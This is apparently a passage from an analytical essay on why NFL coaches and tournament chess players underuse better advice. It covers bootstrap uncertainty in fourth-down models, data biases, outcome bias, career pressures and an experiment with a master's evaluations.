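Brill and colleagues fitted their model to 600,825 plays from 2006 to 2021. These plays come from just 4,101 games, and all the plays in a game share one result, so each result appears about 147 times. This repetition makes the data less useful for choosing between two options than 600,825 independent results would be.

A rough calculation shows that 4,101 games are too few to detect a difference of 1.1 percentage points by directly comparing the win rates of teams that went for it and teams that kicked in the Patriots' position. With a win rate near 40%, a single result has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. For a true difference of that size to equal two standard errors, each group would need 2 × 0.24 / 0.0055², or about 15,900 games. That is nearly four times the number in the whole data set, and very few of those games reached a position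 like this one.

A model can manage with fewer examples of an exact situation because it also learns from similar ones. But it has to estimate how score, clock, field position and team strength interact, and those estimates could have been different with a different set of training games.

To measure this dependence, Brill and colleagues used the *bootstrap*, a method that creates artificial data sets by drawing from the real one. They drew games at random and put each game back before the next draw, so some games appeared several times in the new data set and others not at all. They drew the possessions within each game in the same way, then refitted the whole model to the new data set. They did this 101 times. The confidence level of a recommendation is the percentage of refitted models that give the same advice as the original.

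If they had drawn single plays instead of games, nearly every game would have appeared in every artificial history, and the refitted models' results would have matched too often. Their earlier simulations had shown that even resampling by game understates the uncertainty, so they also applied a correction that widened the intervals.

For the Patriots' play, the field goal was the better choice in 44% of the refitted models. The 90% interval for the gain from going for it ran from −4 to +5 percentage points, so going for it might have been a clear mistake or clearly right, and the data don't show which.

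### How often the advice is clear

Brill and colleagues sorted all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022 by their confidence in the recommendation. They called themselves confident if at least 83% of the refitted models produced the same recommendation, and uncertain if fewer than 67% did. They were confident in 48% of decisions, uncertain about 27%, and in between on the rest. On 44% of plays, the estimated gain from the better choice was below one percentage point.

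A recommendation with a large estimated gain can be less reliable than one with a small gain. When the Chicago Bears faced a fourth down against the New York Jets in 2022, the model estimated that a field goal was better by 4.2 percentage points, yet 40% of the refitted models recommended going for it. In another game that season, the model estimated that a punt by the Baltimore Ravens was better by only 1.3 percentage points, but the 90% interval ran from 0 to 3, so the advice was fairly safe. When analysts publish only the estimated gain, a coach can't tell whether a "strong" recommendation is reliable.

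Coaches often resisted advice to go for it even when that advice was clear. They kicked on 91% of the plays where Brill and colleagues were confident that a kick was better, but went for it on only 49% of the plays where the researchers were confident that going for it was better. Sampling error is a poor explanation for this gap, because both groups of plays met the same standard of confidence.

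The confidence levels show how much a recommendation depends on the particular games in the data, but not whether the model itself is wrong. If every refitted model lacks the same piece of information, they can all make the same mistake. Brill and colleagues give the example of the play a coach has in mind, which public data do not record. The Philadelphia Eagles had a short-yardage play, the "tush push", that succeeded far more often than the league average.

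Baldwin's public model now reports similar confidence figures. A late November 2026 version estimates each play's value with 200 models, each refitted to historical data resampled by game. In the manual, *Functions to Calculate Optimal Fourth Down Decisions in the National Football League*, Baldwin and Carl (2026) warn that the figures do not cover every source of model error.

The same update gives an idea of how large those errors can be. According to nflverse, which distributes the model, the previous version predicted that teams would convert 52% of fourth-down attempts from 2020 to 2026, but they converted 57%. After this and other corrections, the model recommended going for it on 48% of fourth downs in the first nine weeks of the 2026 season, up from 43%. On the whole, the old version had been too cautious, so coaches who thought it too bold were mistaken about the direction of its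 error.

### Two biases in the data

Other errors have made the advice too aggressive. For example, coaches are more likely to go for it when they have a strong offence or have spotted a weakness in the defence. Analysts who estimate the chance of converting from these attempts will therefore overestimate it for the teams that chose to kick.

In *Correcting for preferential bias in NFL fourth-down decision making*, Daly-Grafstein treated the attempts that never happened as missing data. He used a model that jointly estimates whether a team goes for it and whether it would succeed, and allows unrecorded factors to influence both. In plays from 2014 to 2021, teams that had a real choice tended to go for it when their chances were better than one would predict from the recorded facts. When the state of the game forced teams to go for it, their chances tended to be worse than predicted, probably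 because weaker teams are more often in that position. Estimates based only on actual attempts were therefore too high when teams needed few yards and too low when they needed many.

The bias at longer distances is less settled. nflverse found that with eight to ten yards to gain, teams converted 36% of late or desperate attempts but 28% of others, so a model that pools them overestimates the chance of converting an ordinary one. Defences protecting a lead may be more willing to give up yards. Selection can also make kicks look too good, because the teams that try very long field goals mostly have reliable kickers. When nflverse corrected for this, the estimated chance of making a field goal from 55 to 61 yards fell by five to ten percentage points.

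The second bias comes from rounding. The public data list the distance a team needs in whole yards, so "fourth-and-1" can mean anything from a few inches to almost two yards, but the coach can see the difference. Lopez (2019), in *Bigger data, better questions, and a return to fourth down behavior*, measured the actual distances for the 2017 to 2019 seasons with data from tracking chips. On plays recorded as fourth-and-1, teams that went for it typically needed 0.70 yards and teams that kicked needed 0.98. With only inches to gain, teams went for it about 70% of the time and converted 79% of their attempts. At the long end of fourth-and-1, they went for it about 30% of the time and converted 55%.

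Coaches were thus using relevant information that the models lacked, and analysts counted some of the coaches' good decisions as mistakes. Yam and Lopez had carefully paired plays using the recorded data, but this probably made the hidden difference in distance larger. Lopez found that among teams that seemed unlikely to go for it based on that data, those that did were more than half a yard closer to a first down than those that kicked.

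Lopez then repeated their analysis on the newer seasons. The estimated benefit of a bolder strategy fell from 0.35 wins per team per year with rounded distances to 0.22 with exact distances. The average gain per play fell from 3.8 to 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 3.4. Rounding therefore accounted for about 40% of the apparent benefit.

### How much resistance the doubts justify

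A coach loses less on average by ignoring a recommendation when it is uncertain, and Brill and colleagues argue that analysts should not criticise coaches over uncertain plays. But uncertainty alone is not a reason to kick, because the case for kicking rests on the same uncertain estimates. A coach with no further information still does slightly better on average by following the model, provided it isn't biased. A coach who merely found the two options hard to separate would choose each about half the time, but Brill and colleagues estimated that a typical coach in the Patriots' position against the Colts would kick 85% of the time.

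A known bias is a better reason to lean towards kicking, but it has to be large enough to change the decision. On fourth-and-1 between the opponent's 35- and 40-yard lines, Romer found that teams kicked about half the time. He estimated that going for it is better if the chance of converting exceeds 39%. A coach who sees that the team needs almost two yards might expect to convert 55% of the time, as Lopez found, instead of Romer's average of 64%. The gain would be smaller, but going for it would still be clearly better. The two estimates come from different eras, but the margin is wide enough that this probably doesn't matter.

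The same test applies to what a coach knows about the game in progress. With just under four minutes left, the Jacksonville Jaguars led the Cincinnati Bengals by three and had a fourth down seven yards from the end zone, with five yards to gain. *What Liam Coen Means When He Says It's 100% A Go*, by the data company Sports Info Solutions, put their chance of winning at 84% if they went for it and 77% if they kicked. They went for it, failed and lost the game. Their estimated chance of winning was 74% after a failure and 94% after a success, so going for it was the better choice if their chance of converting was above (77 − 74) / (94 − 74), or 15%. The estimated chance of converting was 45%.

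The Jaguars' knowledge of their own players would have justified a kick only if it led them to believe that their chance of converting was a third of the usual figure. For the Patriots, a chance seven percentage points below the usual figure would have been enough, and a struggling quarterback could explain that difference. Errors in the model itself are harder to rule out. Sports Info Solutions notes that another model's win probabilities could differ from its own by five percentage points, which might make a kick slightly better even for the Jaguars.

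Another possible defence is that the advice would stop working if every team followed it, because opponents would prepare for it. Brill and colleagues report that, so far, the success rate has not declined as teams have gone for it more often on fourth down.

Lopez estimates that coaches' better view of the distance explains 0.13 of the 0.35 wins a year they seemed to lose through caution. Other flaws in the estimate may explain more, but some of the corrections in the 2026 update increase the estimated loss. Most of the measured loss therefore still looks like underreliance, at least for a coach who aims to win. In *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023) show that coaches' choices are consistent with a strong dislike of risk.

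The correction also makes the remaining mistake harder for coaches to discover. If good advice adds 0.22 wins a season, it raises the chance of winning each game by less than 1.4 percentage points. Detecting that gain takes about 20,700 games in each group, by the formula for comparing games played with and without an adviser. That is more than three times as many games as Yam and Lopez's estimate implied.

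## How professional coaches respond to advice and to luck

If the benefit of good fourth-down advice takes about 20,000 games to detect, no coach can have discovered it from his own results. Yet coaches go for it on fourth down far more often than they did in 2013, when the New York Times launched its Fourth Down Bot. How they changed, and how they react when a decision fails through bad luck, helps explain why they resisted the advice for so long.

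### How far coaches have moved

The NFL's *Going for it on Fourth Down Becoming the New Norm* (2020) reports that coaches' choices differed widely from the bot's recommendations when it appeared. The best measure of the change is how often coaches go for it when a model favours doing so. In Romer's data from 1998 to 2000, they went for it on about 10% of such plays. In 2017, they went for it on 31% of the plays where the league's own model, which uses tracking data, clearly favoured it, and that share has risen since. For 2018 to 2022, Brill and colleagues found a rate of 49% on plays where they were confident that going for it was the better choice.

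These figures aren't directly comparable. Romer looked only at first quarters and counted every play where going for it was the better choice, even slightly. Brill and colleagues left out plays where the better choice was unclear, which probably raises their figure. Still, the different definitions alone probably don't explain a rise from one play in ten to about half.

Other counts include fourth-down attempts whether or not a model recommended them. The NFL's article covers fourth downs with five yards or fewer to gain, excluding the most critical moments of games. Teams went for it on 26.2% of these plays in 2019, the highest rate in at least two decades. PFF's *Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down* reports that teams averaged a record 30.75 attempts in the 2025 season, up from 16.72 ten years earlier. The season grew from 16 games to 17 over that period,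 but attempts per game still rose by about 70%. Such counts can rise without any coach paying more attention to a model, for example if offences get better at gaining a yard or two.

Coaches also differ widely in ways an average doesn't show. If coaches as a group follow clear advice half the time, some may follow nearly all of it and others very little. NBC Sports' *NFL head coach fourth down decisions* described a split in the 2024 season between coaches who saw no value in the data and coaches who followed it closely. *Lions vs. Patriots matches up this year's two most aggressive head coaches* (Smith, 2026) described the coaches of the Detroit Lions and the Patriots as the most aggressive in the league in November 2026.

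### Working back from choices to preferences

Most studies assume that a coach wants to win and treat any departure from the best choice as a mistake. Sandholtz and colleagues instead assumed that coaches choose perfectly and asked what goal would make their choices correct.

Each option on fourth down can lead to several situations. Sandholtz and colleagues value each situation by the points scored on the play plus the net points the team can then expect over the rest of the game. A coach who cares about the average picks the option with the highest mean value. The coach in their model instead compares options by one *quantile* of their possible values. The τ-quantile is the lowest value for which the probability of a result at or below it is at least τ. At τ = 0.5 it is the median, and at τ = 0.2 it is a fairly bad result that the team will match or beat about 80% of the time. A coach with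 a low τ therefore picks the option whose bad results are least bad.

Suppose going for it succeeds 60% of the time, a success is worth 2 points and a failure −2, and a punt is always worth −0.5.

Average value of going for it: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−2) = 0.4.

A coach who maximises the average goes for it. For a coach with τ = 0.3, going for it is worth −2, because the worst 30% of results are all failures, so he punts. With τ = 0.5 it is worth 2, and he goes for it. In this example, a coach goes for it only if the chance of failure is below τ, or

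p > 1 − τ,

where p is the chance of success. A coach with τ = 0.3 thus needs a chance above 70%, while one who maximises the average needs only 37.5%. A larger reward wouldn't tempt the cautious coach either. If a success were worth 6 points, his 0.3-quantile would still be −2.

A real fourth down has more possible results, but the logic is the same. With four yards to gain at the 38-yard line, all three options are reasonable. The best choice is to punt when τ is low, kick a field goal when it is higher and go for it when it is highest.

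Sandholtz and colleagues used plays from the 2014 to 2022 seasons to work out what a coach with each value of τ would choose in every situation. They then picked the τ that matched the largest share of real decisions, with separate values for the team's own half of the field and the opponent's. They also fitted τ to the recommendations of Baldwin's win-probability model as a benchmark, because a team that is losing late in a game should take risks regardless of its coach's attitude to risk.

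Coaches' choices fitted low quantiles (τ), and their τ was below the model's in nearly every situation. They accepted more risk in the opponent's half than in their own. In their own half, coaches behaved almost alike, and no coach's typical estimated τ was above that of someone who maximises average points. Their tolerance for risk rose over the nine seasons, mostly in the opponent's half. Some of the gap between the coaches and the model may come from error in the model, which inherits the biases that make attempts look too attractive.

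Coaches also changed their behaviour when they were about to lose. When they had less than a 5% chance of winning, they took about as much risk in the opponent's half as the model recommended. When their chance of winning was below 20%, they took far more risk in the fourth quarter than earlier in the game. At higher chances of winning, they took almost the same amount of risk in every quarter.

This suggests that coaches' preference for safety varies with the situation. Fear of blame could explain the change, since few people criticise a coach for going for it when a kick would practically concede the game. But people who dislike risk often accept it once every safe option leads to a loss, so a coach who doesn't fear blame could show the same pattern.

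The method can't tell these motives apart, because it uses only the choices. In the example above, suppose a coach maximises the average but also suffers a personal cost c, measured in points, whenever an attempt fails. He goes for it if

2p − (1 − p)(2 + c) > −0.5.

If c is about 4.3, the coach needs a chance of success above 70% and makes the same choices as the coach with τ = 0.3. A coach with no fear of any kind who mistakes a 70% chance for 37.5% also makes those choices. Sandholtz and colleagues accept that a coach's true goal may mix winning with social conformity and past experience. In BYU's *Risk it or kick it?*, Sandholtz mentions reputation and how owners, managers and fans see the coach, and says the estimated risk preferences reflect all of these.

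### After a failed attempt

Coaches also respond to results that carry little information. In *Updating Beliefs Based on Observed Performance*, Roach and Owens (2024) used play-by-play data to test whether a coach's earlier fourth-down attempts in a game influence his later decisions. Coaches reacted more strongly to earlier failures than to earlier successes, and the reaction to failures made their later decisions worse. The effect came mainly from coaches with a background in coaching offence, who are more involved in these plays and perhaps more accountable for them.

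A coach should react only slightly to one failed attempt, which may be a sign that the opponent's defence is strong that day but is weak evidence of it. Suppose a coach expects to convert 55% of the time, and the true conversion rate varies between games with a standard deviation of five percentage points. By Bayes' rule, one failure should lower his estimate to about 54.4%, and one success should raise it to about 55.5%. Both changes are small and nearly equal in size, so a sensible coach would almost never change a decision because of them, and would not treat failures very differently from successes.

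Mike Smith, who coached the Atlanta Falcons, had been aggressive on fourth down, but in 2012 he went for it only once in 91 qualifying chances, less often than any other coach, and he was similarly passive in 2013. Football Perspective's *Coaches Corner* presents this as a case of learning the wrong lesson from failure. Smith may have had other reasons for the change, and one case is weak evidence about coaches in general.

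### Narrow wins and narrow losses

Basketball offers a cleaner test, because analysts can compare games a team barely won with games it barely lost. A one-point win and a one-point loss reflect almost the same performance, so a coach should respond to them in almost the same way. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) examined whether professional coaches did so.

*The Blame Game*, Price's article in Behavioral Scientist, describes a study of more than 20,000 games in which coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Yet teams that lost by one point and teams that won by one had nearly identical records over the five games before and the five games after. Coaches were also more likely to change their line-ups after losses they should have expected.

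BYU's *Moral victories might spare you losing again* reports a larger gap, in which coaches made changes after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. A 17% increase from one quarter would be only about four percentage points. The larger gap may come from a wider definition of "narrow", since a five-point loss is somewhat worse news than a five-point win. According to BYU, the hasty changes lead to about one extra loss a season, which no coach would notice over 82 games.

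Coaches even reacted to their opponents' free throws, which are shots a team can't defend against. An opponent's success rate varies from night to night in ways the betting markets can't predict, so it shouldn't affect the coach's choice of line-up. But it had a small effect. When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game.

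In an earlier paper with the same title, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011) found a similar pattern among professional football coaches. Across 5,661 games from 25 seasons, a team's mix of passing and running plays was more than twice as persistent from one game to the next after a win as after a loss. This is partly sensible, because a win is evidence that the plan works. But the difference remained when they compared narrow wins with narrow losses, and coaches changed their offence even when the defence was at fault.

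Lefgren and colleagues describe this habit with a small change to Bayes' rule. A coach has two possible plans and updates his belief about which is better from the final margin. He then makes the mistake of counting the win or loss again, as if it were separate evidence, and multiplies or divides the odds by an extra factor. Suppose he is 60% sure of his current plan, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and a one-point result should shift the odds by a factor of just 1.04. With an extra factor of 2, his odds become:

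After a one-point loss: 1.5 / (1.04 × 2) ≈ 0.72, or 42% sure.

After a one-point win: 1.5 × 1.04 × 2 ≈ 3.12, or 76% sure.

The extra factor makes the coach drop the plan after the loss. Without it, he would be 59% or 61% sure and would keep the plan in either case. The error matters most in close games and for coaches who start out not very sure of their plan, as someone trying out a new adviser probably is.

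Lefgren and colleagues cite a laboratory study that comes closer to the decision whether to trust a model, which none of these coaches faced. Most students in the study chose the investment with the clearly higher expected return over a worse one. Of those students, 23% switched to the worse investment for the second round after a bad result, compared with 2% after a good one. A coach with the same habit would abandon good advice after an unlucky loss, or keep ignoring it after a lucky win.

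Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, reproduced the basketball result and found similar behaviour in women's professional basketball, college basketball and professional football. They add that the bias has weakened over time in some instances.

### Lucky players and unlucky coaches

Coaches also misjudge luck when they evaluate others. In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) studied soccer shots that hit the frame of the goal, where a few centimetres decide whether the ball goes in or bounces away. In their data, 2,387 of these shots went in and 10,679 did not (The Conversation, *Skill vs luck*). They matched each scoring shot with non-scoring shots taken within 45 centimetres of the same spot and found no visible difference in the players' skill or performance.

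The scorers nevertheless received much higher ratings from journalists, and their coaches gave them more playing time in the next match. Better play after the goal did not explain this. The benefit was larger when the goal decided the match and when the player was not yet established, according to the University of Technology Sydney (2019). A lucky bounce is not evidence of skill, even for a little-known player, about whom new evidence should otherwise count for more.

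Coaches' own employers treat them the same way. *The Performance Effects of Wise and Unwise Managerial Dismissals* (Flepp and Franck, 2021) separates bad play from bad luck in European soccer using *expected goals*, which adds up each shot's chance of scoring. A team that takes three shots with chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 has 0.8 expected goals, even if none goes in. The paper calls a dismissal "wise" if the team had played badly and "unwise" if its poor results were mainly due to bad luck.

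In a comparison of teams that dismissed their coach with similar teams that kept theirs, wise dismissals improved later performance. Without such a comparison, a club can easily misjudge the effect of a dismissal, because results tend to recover after a run of bad luck whoever is in charge. A club that replaces an unlucky coach will often see an improvement and credit the new one.

Injuries to opponents' key players are another form of luck, since they help a team without reflecting its coach's ability. Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024), in *Outcome Bias Under Pressure*, counted these injuries in the top five European leagues from 2016/17 to 2020/21. This luck affected whether clubs dismissed their coaches, and it had a larger effect when the team was below its pre-season target, mainly because of bad luck.

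Caution can be rational for a coach whose employers judge by results, even if he knows the odds. If he expects them to punish a failed attempt more than a failed kick, their bias shapes his decision.

### Why coaches took so long

In November 2026, two coaches had to explain fourth-down decisions within five days of each other. The Dallas Cowboys led the Eagles 31–10 in the third quarter before the Eagles tied the game. In *Brian Schottenheimer on failed fourth-down try* (Florio, 2026), the Cowboys' coach defends a failed attempt by saying that he trusted his quarterback and his offence. The Sunday before, Liam Coen of the Jaguars kicked a field goal from the 9-yard line while trailing the Giants by eight points with just over three minutes left. The Giants then ran out the clock. In *Liam Coen* (Alper, 2026), he insists that everything favoured the kick and calls going for it a "hope play".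 Coen had earlier gone for it against the Bengals and lost, so he has had to explain a defeat after each choice.

According to Ruscio and Guiliano, coaches usually reason that if they kick and lose, fans and the media will blame the players, but if they go for it on fourth down and fail, they will be called reckless. Yam and Lopez's *Quantifying the causal effects of conservative fourth down decision making* quotes Bill Cowher, a former coach, as saying that the one failure that loses a game is something the head coach "has to live with, not the professor".

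Coaches sometimes face this criticism even when they win. In November 2024, the Eagles failed on both fourth-down attempts and still beat the Jaguars 28–23. In *The reward isn't always greater than the risk for aggressive coaches*, Maaddi (2024) wrote that Eagles coach Nick Sirianni "got away with" his decisions. Those decisions still dominated the conversation after the game (Newsday, 2024).

The most direct evidence that career concerns affect coaches' decisions comes from college football. In *Decision-making on the hot seat and the short list*, Owens and Roach (2018) used information available before each season to predict which coaches would lose their jobs after it. The coaches at greater risk went for it on fourth down less often, so they do not appear to have gambled to save their jobs. Failed attempts during the season cannot have produced this link, because the predictions used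 only earlier information. The main weakness is that coaches in danger often have weaker teams, which should go for it less in some situations. Owens and Roach adjusted for other relevant data, but no such adjustment is perfect.

Coaches' fear of losing their jobs explains that difference better than the other explanations. A coach's doubts about a model, or his knowledge of his players, should not depend on whether he is about to lose his job. Outcome bias alone wouldn't produce the difference either, unless coaches at risk of losing their jobs are more prone to it.

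Local knowledge explains part of the caution, since coaches could see the exact distance to gain and the models lacked that information. But it can't easily explain why coaches kicked far more often in 2000 than in 2022, since they knew their players and could see the ball just as well in both years.

Coaches' doubts about the models are harder to dismiss. Even the analysts at Wharton were puzzled when their own model gave a 44% chance of gaining five yards, because they would have guessed closer to a third. A coach could reasonably react the same way. But doubts about single estimates don't explain why coaches so often kicked when the advice was clearly to go for it. Distrust of the models as a whole could explain that.

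Some coaches object to the whole approach. In Pro Football Network's *Former Cowboys Head Coach, Ex-NFL QB Rip Analytics Movement*, former Cowboys coach Jason Garrett credits analytics with pushing coaches to go for it more often, but calls fourth downs "singular decisions". He has a fair point if he means that an average can miss something specific to one game, but he is wrong if he means that probabilities only matter over many repetitions. Even a coach who faces a choice only once does better to take an 84% chance of winning than a 77% chance.

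Outcome bias best explains why coaches retreat after a failure, but it doesn't by itself explain why they preferred to kick in the first place, since kicks fail too. They probably prefer kicking because its failures are less visible. A failed attempt is over in seconds and is clearly the coach's responsibility, while the harm from a punt emerges over the following plays and may look like the defence's fault. A coach who learns from what he sees will therefore be too cautious even if he gives wins and losses equal weight.

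Some coaches stay aggressive after their decisions fail. In the conference championship game of January 2024, the Lions led the San Francisco 49ers 24–7 at half-time, then twice went for it on fourth down instead of kicking a field goal, failed both times and lost. Critics of analytics still commonly cite those decisions, but the Lions' coach was again one of the two most aggressive in 2026. According to PFF's review of the 2025 season, the Cleveland Browns and the Giants had a good process on fourth down but poor results. Both teams have since changed their head coach, though two cases can't show that the fourth-down decisions had anything to do with it.

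Coaches may have gone for it more often since 2013 because they came to trust the models, or only because they became less afraid of following them. As more coaches go for it, a failed attempt looks less eccentric and should draw less blame, even if nobody's opinion of the models changes. Comparing coaches with secure and insecure jobs over the same years could help separate these explanations. If blame was the main obstacle, coaches with secure jobs should have started going for it more often first, and the others should have followed once it became normal.

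## Tournament chess players shown a master's evaluation

Football coaches may ignore a model because they distrust it, fear blame, or have been put off by an unlucky result. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, tested how experts use better advice when these reasons hardly apply. In the summer of 2023, they recruited 102 players at chess tournaments in Lebanon and asked them to evaluate positions from past games. Both advisers were human, so players' opinions of machines should not have affected how they used the advice. Players answered under a number instead of their name and did not learn the correct answers during the task.

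Chess players measure an advantage in pawns. The four possible answers for each position were an advantage of 0.7 or 2.4 pawns for either White or Black. These advantages correspond to winning chances of about 60% and 80%, counting a draw as half a win. Chess engines supplied the correct answers.

Players had eight minutes to evaluate ten positions. They then saw an adviser's answers to the same positions and had four minutes to revise their own. They repeated this with ten new positions and a different adviser. One adviser was an International Master (the second-highest title in chess) with an Elo rating of 2,335. The rated players averaged 1,490, and none was rated as high as the master. The other adviser was a casual player without a rating. The master was right on 75% of the positions and the casual player on 15%, which is worse than guessing.

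The researchers told 54 players how strong each adviser was. The other 48 knew only that the adviser was equally likely to be either one. Nobody learned how accurate the advisers were.

### Half the disagreements with the master

Bouacida and colleagues split the players into a stronger and a weaker half. After seeing the master's answers, the stronger half improved from 41.2% correct to 50.8%, and the weaker half from 32.9% to 42.5%. Both gained 9.6 percentage points, but the exact tie is partly luck. If the baseline is each half's average over both rounds, the gains are 9.0 and 11.3 points.

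If players had followed advice whenever the adviser was more likely than they were to be right, the stronger half would have gained another 22.0 points and the weaker half another 30.0. The stronger half therefore achieved only about 30% of the possible improvement, and the weaker half only about 24%.

These figures exaggerate the mistake of players who did not know who was advising them, because they cover only the rounds with the master. Those players could also have been advised by the casual player, and following that advice would have hurt them. Players who knew the master's rating still missed 21.1 points in the stronger half and 27.7 in the weaker half, a difference that could be due to chance.

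The table shows what players did when their first answer differed from the adviser's. The last four columns are percentages of those disagreements.

| Players | Adviser | Disagreed at first | Kept own answer | Adopted adviser's answer | Moved closer | Moved further away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | Master, identified | 66.5% | 46.8% | 39.2% | 12.3% | 1.8% |
| Stronger half | Master, identified | 58.2% | 52.5% | 42.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
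| Weaker half | Casual player, identified | 72.2% | 78.8% | 14.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| Stronger half | Casual player, identified | 73.2% | 83.9% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Weaker half | Unidentified | 70.6% | 64.3% | 27.3% | 6.3% | 2.2% |
| Stronger half | Unidentified | 67.0% | 79.7% | 15.3% | 3.3% | 1.7% |

Players who knew they disagreed with a master still kept their own answer about half the time. Some weaker players moved closer to the master's answer without adopting it. Only an exact answer paid, so this compromise could win only if the master was wrong. In a forecasting task, by contrast, moving halfway towards a better estimate usually reduces the error.

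Players also overrelied on advice a little. They sometimes adopted the answer of an adviser they knew to be a casual player, and their accuracy fell by three or four points after his advice, though chance could explain a drop that large.

### When refusing the master makes sense

Consider a player who is right a third of the time and an adviser who is right three quarters of the time. Suppose that their errors are independent and that each wrong answer is equally likely. They can then disagree in three ways:

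Adviser right, player wrong: 2/3 × 3/4 = 0.500.

Player right, adviser wrong: 1/3 × 1/4 = 0.083.

Both wrong, with different answers: 2/3 × 1/4 × 2/3 = 0.111.

The player and the adviser disagree on 69% of positions, close to the 66.5% on which weaker players disagreed with the identified master. When they disagree, the adviser is right 72% of the time (0.500/0.694) and the player is right 12% of the time, so a player with no special knowledge of the position should switch to the adviser's answer.

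Sometimes a player does know something special, perhaps because a similar position came up in one of their own games. If c is the player's chance of being right about this position before seeing the advice, keeping the answer is better when

c × 1/4 > (1 − c) × 3/4, or c > 3/4.

The player has to be surer of this one answer than the master's general record would justify for the master's.

A player who is right only a third of the time can rarely have good reason to be 75% sure of an answer. Guessing is right 25% of the time, so if the player is 75% sure on a share s of positions and guesses on the rest, then 0.75s + 0.25(1 − s) = 1/3, and s is one sixth. The player and the master will agree on most of those positions, so those positions make up only 10% of their disagreements. No other pattern of well-founded confidence gives a higher figure. For the stronger half of players, the figure is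 21%. The two groups actually refused the master's answer in 47% and 53% of disagreements.

Players may have underestimated the master, since they knew only the master's rating. If they thought the master was right 55% of the time, private knowledge could justify refusing the advice up to 24% of the time in the weaker half and about 50% in the stronger half. The stronger players' refusals are therefore harder to call mistakes given what they knew, although the 50% figure assumes their confidence was distributed in the way that justifies the most refusals.

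The weaker players' scores show no sign of private knowledge. Those who knew the master's rating ended up right about 47% of the time, 27.7 points below the master's 75%. If they had chosen at random which disagreements to concede, adopting the master's answer in 39.2% of them would have added 0.665 × 0.392 × (0.72 − 0.12), or about 16 points, to a starting score of 33%. That gives 49%, so they seem to have been no better than chance at spotting the master's errors.

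People in other experiments also give their own information too much weight, but less so. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 experiments in which people could learn from others' choices. On average, they went against their own information only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) reanalysed mostly the same data with a better estimate of those odds and put the threshold at about 1.6 to 1. In the example above, the odds in favour of the master's answer over the player's are 6 to 1.

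### When the adviser is unidentified

Players who did not know which adviser they had showed no ability to tell good advice from bad. They kept their own answers only about two percentage points less often when the advice came from the master, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among players who knew, the difference was about 19 points.

A player could try to identify the adviser by counting how often they agree. Among the stronger half of players, those who knew their adviser had initially agreed with the master on 41.8% of positions and with the casual player on 26.8%. Each agreement multiplies the odds that the adviser is the master by 41.8/26.8, or 1.56, and each disagreement multiplies them by 58.2/73.2, or 0.80. A stronger player who agrees with the master on four positions out of ten, about the expected number, should be only 60% sure that the adviser is the master. Weaker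 players learn almost nothing this way, because they agreed with the two advisers at similar rates (33.5% and 27.8%).

Agreement can also mislead if a bad adviser makes the same mistakes as the person being advised. *The Expert and The Charlatan*, an experiment on economic policy advice, included an inaccurate adviser whose answers resembled those of a typical participant. Bouacida and colleagues cite it as another case in which people failed to tell good advice from bad.

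An adviser who is equally likely to be either person is right 45% of the time on average. The weaker half of players should usually follow such advice, but the stronger half, who were right about 41% of the time alone, have little to gain from it. The difficulty of telling good advice from bad therefore justifies much of the stronger players' caution towards an unidentified adviser, but it can't explain why players who knew the master's rating refused the advice half the time.

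### Overconfidence and the wish for control

Ratings don't prevent overconfidence, although Bouacida and colleagues argue that players must have known their relative ability because they had ratings. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, who on average put their own ability 89 Elo points above their rating. The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves most, and the top players were accurate. A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed to deserve. Most of the weaker half in Lebanon had no rating to check their self-assessment against.

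An error of 89 points is still far too small for a typical player to feel equal to the master. Someone rated 1,490 who believes they play at 1,579 should expect to score about one point in 80 games against an opponent rated 2,335. If overconfidence explains the refusals, players must be overconfident about their particular answers rather than their overall strength. Bouacida and colleagues didn't ask players how sure they were of each answer, so the data can't confirm this.

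People may also value having their own answer count, even when they know someone else's is better. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, measured this preference separately from overconfidence. Participants estimated how likely they and a partner were to answer quiz questions correctly, then chose whose answer to bet on. Based on their own estimates, they should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time to maximise their earnings, but they did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up 8 to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control. In an earlier draft, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) attributed about a third of participants' excess bets on themselves to the wish for control and the rest to overconfidence.

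A preference for control of that size would not be enough to make a well-informed player reject the master's evaluation. In the worked example, a player who keeps their own answer lowers their chance of being right from 72% to 12% and gives up five sixths of the expected payment. A player who greatly underestimates the master would think the loss much smaller, so the preference and the misjudgment could together cause rejections that neither would cause alone.

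Bouacida and colleagues measured the wish for control directly, with five questions such as whether players liked to make their own decisions. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024) reported in a draft, *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, that players who expressed a stronger wish for control kept their answers more often. In the final version, they found no such link. The estimate had hardly changed, but its margin of error grew once the analysis accounted for answers from the same player being related. Five questions and about a hundred players make a weak test, so a wish for control could still matter.

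*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) provides better evidence that the reluctance isn't specific to machines. In hiring and forecasting tasks, participants delegated too rarely to both human and AI agents, even after learning that the agents performed better, and they were more reluctant to delegate to the human. Estache (2025) reports that people's preference for control disappeared when the alternative was a lottery with an equal chance of using their own answer or a partner's. This resembles the finding that forecasters accept a model more readily if they can adjust it slightly.

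But the chess players never had to delegate, because they kept the final say on every position even if they chose the master's answer. If control mattered to them, they must have wanted the answer itself to be theirs. They may also have been reluctant to drop an answer they had already worked out. Testing this would require a group that saw the advice before answering.

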